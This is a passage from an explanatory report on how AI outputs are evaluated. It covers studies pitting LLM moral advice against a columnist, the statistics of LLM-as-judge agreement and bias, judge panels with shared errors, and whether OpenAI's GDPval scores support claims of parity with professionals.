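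Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Nine hundred people recruited online rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct", according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder reported that nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

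The preprint's title said that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist in providing moral guidance. The journal version has a more accurate title, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told *Scientific American* that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. If so, raters could give low scores to Appiah's best advice.

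More expert readers would help to answer Marcus, but there have been very few so far. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that the styles would be similar. They also chose dilemmas that appeared after the model's release, because GPT-4o may have seen some of Dillion's dilemmas during training. In a pilot, participants chose between the two pieces of advice without knowing the source. People recruited online preferred GPT-4's 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only 11 panel members made these choices, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so the result is consistent with experts clearly preferring either adviser.

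In the main experiment, with 642 people recruited online, GPT-4's advice won 53.7% of the time when the source was hidden and 46.8% when it was shown. The advice was identical, so showing the source lowered GPT-4's win rate by about seven percentage points. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found a related effect when they gave 162 people an LLM with a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. How people's opinion of the model changed with use depended on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not on the quality of the work they produced with it. Hiding the source is therefore essential when the aim is to grade the answer.

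A win rate of 53.7% is a lead of 26 Elo points, far less than the 194 in contract law. This comparison is loose because the studies differ in their models, judges and subjects. But Appiah was writing for publication, while the law professors had three minutes, so the size of an AI's lead over experts may depend a good deal on how much effort the experts could make.

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its advice is good. To distinguish expertise from its appearance, researchers need tests that an unreliable adviser would fail even if it wrote well.

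Consistency is one such test, and it needs no answer key. In the early study *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Its arguments were well phrased but not very deep, yet they still influenced people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change an LLM's moral judgment. Newer models may be more consistent, but someone who reads one piece of advice can't tell whether the model would have defended the opposite view just as fluently if the question had been worded differently.

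*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that even a perfectly consistent adviser could be consistently wrong, and that philosophers dispute whether moral expertise exists. The studies of Appiah's column support only the narrower conclusion that many members of the public find an LLM's written advice about as good as a respected columnist's. This is relevant to predicting whether people will follow such advice, but it doesn't establish that the model reasons well about morality.

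### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Researchers usually combine several graders' verdicts by taking the majority, which treats the minority as mistaken. Some minority verdicts are mistakes, since a professor on the two-hundredth comparison may misread an answer or click the wrong button. But experts also disagree after careful thought. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks, according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. MedEthEx, an early program for giving advice on medical ethics, learned from the verdicts of a single ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed.

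An individual grader may also think that two verdicts are equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Under *forced choice*, the grader must still pick one verdict. The alternative is to let the grader mark every verdict they find reasonable, which gives a *response set*. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can be "yes", "no" or both.

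The difference matters when researchers use human verdicts to choose an LLM judge. Suppose experts decide whether each of 100 answers would mislead a student. They all agree on 60 answers. On the other 40 they think either verdict is reasonable, but say "no" when they have to choose. Two LLM judges then grade the same answers:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear answers | 50 | 60 |
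| Says "no" on the 40 unclear answers | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with the experts' forced choices | 90% | 70% |
| Verdicts the experts consider reasonable | 90% | 100% |

Forced choice makes Judge A look much better than Judge B, even though Judge A made ten real mistakes and Judge B made none. Judge A looks better only because it tends to choose the same verdict as the experts when either verdict is acceptable.

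Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. However, a lazy grader using response sets can mark everything as reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the work, therefore distinguishes verdicts that a grader would consistently endorse after careful thought from those recorded while inattentive.

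Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick as a judge to extend the contract-law comparison to 11 AI systems. It ranked all of them above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. They had chosen Maverick by its agreement with the professors' forced choices, and it agreed with the majority as often as the best-aligned professor did. But a judge that always chose the LLM's answer over the professor's would also have agreed with the majority most of the time, so the check doesn't show whether Maverick can identify good legal explanations or tends to pick the same answers as the professors when two are about equally good.

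Forced choice may also have inflated the headline win rate. Professors had to pick one answer even if the choice felt "like a coin toss", on the grounds that such choices would look random in the overall data. They would look random only if the professors didn't consistently favour one side when breaking ties. Suppose the two answers were equally good in half of all pairs, and the professors always chose the LLM's answer in those cases, perhaps because it was slightly longer. If the LLMs won half of the remaining pairs, their overall win rate would be 75%.

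The real advantage was probably larger than in this extreme example, because the professors also flagged the LLMs' answers as harmful much less often. A "both are fine" option would have shown how much larger. Showing each professor some of the same pairs again a few weeks later would have helped separate carelessness from real disagreement, since careless choices often change the second time.

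## Tests of LLM judges: agreement, shared errors and missing reference answers

Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick to rank 11 AI systems because it agreed with the law professors as often as the best-aligned professor did. The idea that an LLM judge is good enough if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other goes back to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers.

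Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a person made the same choice on the opening questions 85% of the time, while two people did so 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%. The researchers concluded that a strong LLM judge could stand in for human graders, who are slow and expensive.

A biased judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other, which is a reasonable limit on the agreement to expect from any judge. Suppose 62 of 100 pairs of answers have an obvious winner and the other 38 are so close that people choose at random. Two people will agree on the 62 and, by chance, on about 19 of the others, for a total of about 81%. A judge that picks the obvious winners and otherwise always picks the longer answer will also agree with each person about 81% of the time, even though it decides all 38 close pairs on length.

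GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on which models were being compared, rising from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. These people called the judgment reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or it may just have written persuasive explanations.

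### Twenty-one judges on three tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test, with 21 LLM judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement, a gap the researchers attribute to agreement by chance.

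Chance agreement can't fully explain why the kappas are lower than the raw agreement figures. A judge can choose either answer or call a tie, and if those three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one-third. An agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 1/3) / (2/3), or about 0.78. The reported kappas correspond to an agreement of only 58% to 67%, close to what Zheng and colleagues found when they counted ties. The raw figures probably leave out ties, while the kappas include them.

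Correcting for chance lowers the human standard too. By the same calculation, the 63% agreement between people in 2023 is a kappa of roughly 0.45, so many of the 21 judges still match people on MT-Bench. The 2023 argument survives this correction. It does less well when the judges face other tests. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The table gives kappas for five of the judges:

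| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Llama ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax rose from 17th to 5th. Some movement is expected because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's low JudgeBench score is a real weakness, because it predicted people's preferences about as well as the leading judges did but was far worse at recognising a correct answer. A team that chose its judge on MT-Bench alone could easily have picked Llama.

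JudgeBench scores also show how much the best judges have improved. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6%. In the 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96%. GPT-4o scored 67% in that test, so part of the gain comes from differences in procedure.

### Agreement on models and agreement on answers

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading LLMs, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, score the writing of 32 models on 100 tasks. They repeated this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, giving 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation between their scores for individual answers was lower, at 0.72. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which also counts differences in how severely the judges score, was 0.67.

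Much of this contrast, which Song and colleagues call a paradox, comes from averaging each model's scores over 100 tasks. The models were also very unequal, with average scores between 1.2 and 7.8 out of 10, so three competent judges would almost certainly rank them similarly. The result supports using LLM judges to tell weak models from strong ones. It gives much less support to relying on a single score, as developers do when they use a judge's scores to reward individual answers during training.

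Judges agreed poorly on some of the best writing. The ICC averaged 0.75 for models without instruction training but was only 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model. Part of the drop may reflect how similar the answers were, as with the surgeons' accuracy marks. Either way, comparing leading models means relying on the scores that judges agree on least.

In the main experiment, the judges used the same checklist. Song and colleagues also had each judge write its own criteria for grading the work of two models, and the average correlation between judges fell to 0.24. When the judges wrote their own criteria under five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to 0.62. The researchers conclude that most reported agreement comes from the shared rubric rather than shared judgment.

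This is a useful warning, but the headings may simply have led the judges to grade the same thing, which would be less worrying. Judges with different criteria are grading different things, so their scores should differ. The study collected no human grades, so it can't show which scores were better.

One case does support the researchers' suspicion. A model wrote an investment pitch that forecast rapid growth for a private tutoring company in China, where the government had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in 2021. Using the ordinary checklist, Claude gave the pitch 9.3 and Gemini 9.9, and none of the three judges noticed the ban. The researchers then had the judges recall relevant facts before grading. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less, but two of them were now grading the business plan instead of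 its presentation.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam essay marks of 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The averages are close, at 5.3 for the examiners and 5.7 for the LLM judges, but the LLM judges gave similar marks, in a range where no examiner's mark fell. The harshest examiner gave minimal credit because the essay never cited the decisive section of the law. The LLM judges also noticed the omission but still classed the reasoning as acceptable, and their agreement doesn't establish how many marks the essay should lose for it.

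Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far such agreement goes. Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two graders:

| Quality scored | Two people | Two LLM judges | A person and an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
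| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

For linguistic acceptability, the LLM judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% of the human level. It was 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality, which covers requirements that a grader can verify.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe this as a difference between subjective and objective criteria. That fits linguistic acceptability, but whether an answer contains an invented fact is an objective question. The judges may have done badly on hallucinations because they had nothing to check the facts against.

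Larger panels helped more on some tasks than others. The average of all five LLM judges correlated at about 0.63 with human ratings of task quality, compared with 0.55 for a single person. It fell slightly short of a person on hallucinations (0.41 against 0.44) and linguistic acceptability (0.38 against 0.43). The researchers project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not close those two gaps, but the gaps are small and the projection extrapolates from only five judges. The results were much worse for health advice, where LLM judges choosing the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people.

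Clearer rubrics may not make LLM judges agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five judges on material that included news summaries and HealthBench replies. After the researchers clarified the rubrics without using any human grades, the judges agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

### One impression, five scores

When LLM judges and people give similar scores for the same quality, researchers have *convergent evidence* that both are measuring it. But sound answers are often clear as well, so a judge that rewards clarity will partly agree with people about soundness. *Discriminant evidence* shows that scores for different qualities really do differ. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed putting both kinds of evidence in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It needs at least two qualities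 and at least two ways of measuring each. These correlations are invented:

| | People: soundness | People: clarity | LLM judge: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: clarity | 0.40 | | |
| LLM judge: soundness | 0.45 | 0.50 | |
| LLM judge: clarity | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The convergent evidence looks decent, with correlations between the judge's scores and people's of 0.45 for soundness and 0.60 for clarity. The discriminant evidence is bad, which reporting only the 0.45 would hide. The judge's soundness scores correlate more strongly with people's clarity scores (0.50) than with their soundness scores. The judge's own two scores are also nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.93, although people treat soundness and clarity as fairly distinct (0.40).

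In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges compare answers to Arena-Hard Auto, a test built from 500 difficult questions that users had put to chatbots. They assessed correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so high marks on all five may reflect one impression of the answer rather than five separate assessments.

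Feuer and colleagues analysed only the LLM judges' scores, so their data cover only one part of the table. Some correlation is natural, because correct answers are often complete. But correctness and style seem unlikely to be so closely correlated.

The five scores didn't explain the overall verdicts well either. They accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about a tenth for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning mode off. Converting the verdicts to Elo ratings hid this, because the conversion discards much of the detail in individual verdicts. After conversion, the scores appeared to explain all of the variation for GPT-4o-mini.

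All four judges are weak by current standards, and newer ones may separate the criteria better. A developer can test this by having people score a sample on two of the criteria and filling in the table. A simpler check is to break the logic of an answer without changing its prose, which should lower the soundness score but not the style score.

### Order, length and family

The early judges had severe position bias, which shows up when the two answers are swapped. Zheng and colleagues found that on pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time. By 2026 some judges had almost no position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time.

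Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with an alpha of 0.99 across identical runs, so running it again would mostly have reproduced the same biased verdicts. Position bias can get worse on harder material. Swapping the order of the answers changed Llama's verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs. Counting those verdicts as ties is fair to both answers, but it leaves a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs undecided, so the judge is not much use for hard questions.

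Judges' preference for length has probably weakened. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. However, they used a single set of instructions and warn against generalising, and their measure is weaker than the padding test because it doesn't hold the content constant. But the three models that marked British psychology essays in the OPRAISE study still favoured longer ones.

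The evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is mixed. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought their data too limited to settle the question. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises later work in which judges did favour their own writing, apparently in part because the text was familiar. If so, a judge could also favour another company's model that writes in a similar style. Mukherjee and colleagues found no family preference on health questions after allowing for the quality of the answers. The safest course is to check any ranking with a judge from a different developer, though both judges could still favour the same style.

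### Panels that repeat one another's mistakes

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so two of the judges are redundant. A panel can even be less accurate than its members. If each pair of judges is wrong together on 10% of questions and all three are right on the other 70%, each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

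Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for nine LLMs from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The effective number of independent judges is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, *n* is 9 / 4.13 = 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, *n* could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

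The majority verdict of the nine judges was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" must be reasonable minority readings. People also share errors, but the human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, much higher than the judges' 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar shortfall, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Treating every vote in that study as independent would have understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, making confidence intervals about 40% too narrow.

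Differences in model family and prompt style did not explain the shared errors, so picking judges from different companies may help less than expected. Judges also share errors when they grade with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge made on HealthBench criteria. Three LLM judges repeated the mistake in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

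Kohli also found that the best single judge did as well as the panel or better. On a second set of sentences, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the panel. Panels are still useful because nobody knows which judge is best without labels to check against, and a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad one. However, a panel's unanimous verdict isn't equivalent to several independent opinions.

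*GPBam* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, uses a panel more carefully. Judges from three developers mark each essay, and the median mark counts, which limits the effect of one very harsh or lenient judge. As controls, the judges also mark each case's official solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. The official solution should clearly score highest. If all three judges gave the restated facts a good mark, their agreement would not be evidence that they can grade legal reasoning.

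### Grading without a reference answer

When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least one of the problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. Telling it to work out its own answer before grading reduced the failures to six. They fell to three when GPT-4 first solved each problem without seeing the other answers and was then given its solution as a reference.

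Newer judges still have this problem. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, July 2026) reported tests in three languages in which judges without a reference tended to give wrong answers credit. In some experiments, adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their correct-or-incorrect decisions. The changes generally agreed with human verdicts on a subset of the answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own.

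Judges without a reference can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about statistics from a body of research on solar cells. Claude Opus had no way to look up these statistics, and without the answer key it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. A judge that can't check an answer probably relies on how plausible it seems, so it accepts mistakes that sound familiar and rejects correct answers that are surprising. In a safety test, such a judge might reject an unusual plan that would work.

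Giving a judge a reference answer works well when only one answer is acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct items and on incorrect ones) from 0.645 to 0.919 in a test on 500 pairs. Part of the gain is mechanical, because a correct answer simply repeats the reference. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more sentences that contained no error. That increase was small, and its statistical significance depended on the scoring method.

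References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered correct although the official references implied they were wrong. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given relevant facts instead scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Judges may also fail to follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) traces some failures to conflicts between the reference and what the judge learned in training.

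For open-ended reasoning, it is usually better to give the judge facts than a model answer. With the Bank of England's staff report and the latest pay data, a judge grading the two votes on interest rates could catch a false claim about wages.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Researchers who have human verdicts on a sample of answers can measure more than how often the judge agrees with them. *BenGER* (2026), another test of German legal reasoning, measures how far the judge's marks are from human marks on average and how closely the two correlate. It calculates kappa at the pass mark, where a disagreement matters most. It also reports the ICC between human reviewers, to show how much agreement anyone could expect, and tests whether the judge could replace one of them.

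For yes-or-no grades, the most useful figures are the share of good answers and the share of bad answers that the judge passes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting error rates of this kind for each checklist item. A reliability coefficient for the whole rubric can rise when a judge's errors cluster, so a high value may be a bad sign.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones, which is 450, and 30% of the bad ones, which is 150. It therefore reports a pass rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. If *g* is the share of good answers it passes and *b* is the share of bad answers it passes, the correction is

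true rate = (reported rate − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

In this example, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The judge's errors also make models look more alike. If a second model's true rate is 60%, the judge passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66% of its answers, so a real lead of ten points appears as six. The correction restores the full lead, but it magnifies random error by the same factor. With a worse judge that passes 70% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the correction multiplies sampling error in the reported rate by five, so a lead of a few points could easily be noise.

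The formula corrects a rate but can't correct individual verdicts, because it doesn't identify which 150 of the 600 answers the judge passed are bad.

The correction also assumes that *g* and *b* are the same for every model. Suppose a new model is also right 50% of the time, but writes its bad answers so persuasively that the judge passes half of them. The judge then passes 70% of all its answers. Correcting this with the old value of *b* gives (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 67%, so the new model appears to be 17 points better than the old one. Researchers therefore need new labels for each model they compare.

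The number of ground-truth labels needed depends partly on how capable the judge is. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut that number by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one. This is a serious limit for developers testing their strongest model, because they may have no stronger judge.

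Finally, "good" in the formula means only that the labeller called the answer good. If the harshest Thai examiner labelled the sample, the corrected rate would estimate the share of essays that examiner would pass, not the share the other two would pass. The correction also can't find mistakes that the labellers missed. If experts call 50% of the answers good but all overlook a flaw in one in ten of those, the formula will still return 50%, although only 45% of the answers are sound.

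## GDPval: claims that AI matches professionals and that models match each other

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on the kind of work that employers pay professionals to produce, and professionals judge the results. OpenAI has used it to claim that a model performs at or above the level of human experts. Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks, with LLM judges, to rank models against each other. The claim that a model matches professionals needs different evidence from the claim that two models match each other.

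### Professionals judging professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on a computer. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. In one, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a touring band's audio technician has to draw a one-page plan of the stage, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

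Experts in each task's occupation graded the 220 tasks by ranking unlabelled deliverables, with the request and any reference files in front of them. The average comparison took over an hour, compared with about 45 seconds for the contract-law professors. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

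Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as better than the professional's or as good. (The paper's next sentence says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit this figure.)

Two experts grading the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, according to the paper. An automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time. These figures are not the share of identical verdicts. An appendix gives each verdict a number *H*: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. The agreement between two graders is then

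agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all the deliverables. A tie against a win therefore counts as half an agreement.

The formula doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two graders choosing at random would still score 52% if each preferred the model 35% of the time, preferred the professional 53% of the time and called a tie 12% of the time. Correcting for this turns the experts' 70.8% (before rounding) into a kappa of 0.39 and the automated grader's 65.7% into 0.28. On these assumptions, the automated grader achieves less than three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, although its uncorrected score is only five points lower.

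Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha "less directly applicable" because the verdicts are ordered. That is a weak reason, since weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered verdicts. The true kappas may differ from the ones given here, because the published figures average over strong and weak models, and graders agree more easily about weak ones.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

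In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons judged by human experts, and called it the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". It later reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 82.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

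OpenAI then stopped reporting GDPval scores in its main announcements. Its July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), instead gave ratings from Artificial Analysis' version of the test. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra also included no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

A score near 50% could mean that about half of a model's deliverables were at least as good as a professional's. People may also take it to mean something stronger, that the model's work is as good as a professional's overall, or even stronger, that the model could do the professional's job. The score directly supports only the first claim.

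### Why ties matter

OpenAI's measure counts a tie as a success for the model. Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50:

| Way of counting | Model | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 30% | 50% |
| Wins plus ties | 50% | 70% |
| Ties as half-wins | 40% | 60% |
| Ties excluded | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The model's score of 50% on wins plus ties is below parity, because the professionals score 70% on the same measure. If their work were equally good, each side would win as often as it lost, and with 20% ties each would score 60%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows wins alone by default on its GDPval page. On that measure, equally good work would score 40%.

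Counting ties as half-wins avoids the problem, because equal quality always comes out at 50%. But there is also a case for OpenAI's method, since an employer who can get equally good work for far less money may well call that a success. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work on the 220 tasks, gives a tie the full value of the professional's deliverable and a loss no value. For that purpose, 50% has no special significance, because it only means that half of the work was worse than what the employer had before.

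OpenAI's headline scores don't separate wins from ties, but they still limit what the answer can be:

| Model | Wins or ties | Losses | Won more than it lost if ties were below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | (impossible) |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 69.8% |

Claude Opus 4.1 lost more comparisons than it won, regardless of how many were ties. GPT-5.2 probably won more than it lost. If it didn't, at least 42% of its comparisons were ties, which is unlikely given that graders spent an hour on each one. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 not to have won more than they lost, about two-thirds or more of their comparisons would have to be ties, which is very hard to believe. OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.2 is therefore plausible if "at or above" refers to which deliverable experts preferred.

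### Testing for parity

A conventional significance test can't establish parity, since a study can fail to rule out a difference of zero simply because it is small. For example, ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time will often show no significant bias.

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that two groups perform about the same. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, and then have to show that the true difference is smaller in either direction. The usual method runs one test for each direction. With a 5% error rate for each test, the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

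A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the model is worse by more than the margin, so only the lower end of the interval matters. Medical researchers use these tests to show that a cheaper or safer drug works nearly as well as the standard one. They also suit an employer who would be happy for the model to do better than a professional.

Take 50% as parity for the moment, with a margin of 5 points. If each of the 220 tasks counts as one observation, the standard error of Claude Opus 4.1's score is

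√(0.476 × 0.524 / 220) = 0.034

or 3.4 points. The 90% interval is 1.645 times as wide on each side, about 5.5 points, and runs from 42.1% to 53.1%. Because it extends below 45%, the model fails both tests. A conventional test wouldn't find a difference from 50% either, since the 95% interval runs from 41.0% to 54.2%. The result is compatible with parity and also with the model being clearly worse.

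With 220 observations, even a score of exactly 50% would have failed the equivalence test, because the interval would have run from 44.5% to 55.5%. The full set of 1,320 tasks would have been large enough to pass at the same score of 47.6%, with an interval from 45.3% to 49.9%.

Counting ties as successes makes the case for parity weaker still. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, equally good work would have scored 55%, which is outside even the 95% interval.

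Statistics can't determine the margin, because it depends on how the work will be used. A difference of 5 points may not matter for internal slide decks, but it could matter a great deal for discharge instructions to patients. Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results, since almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough.

### Repeated grading and grading errors

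OpenAI's nine comparisons per task provide more information than one, but they are not independent, because they share the same request and the same professional's deliverable. If the professional did unusually poor work on that task, the model could win all nine. Treating all 1,980 comparisons as independent would wrongly shrink Claude Opus 4.1's interval to plus or minus 1.8 points, and the model would pass the equivalence test.

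The formula Kohli used for nine LLM judges also applies here. If the average correlation between comparisons on the same task is 0.3, nine comparisons carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 2.6 independent ones. The interval is then plus or minus 3.4 points, from 44.2% to 51.0%, and the model narrowly fails. It would pass only if the correlation were below about 0.12, which seems unlikely because two graders are often looking at the same pair of deliverables.

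OpenAI needs to test the model on more tasks to show how it would do on others. As with the examination essays, extra graders and extra attempts can't show this.

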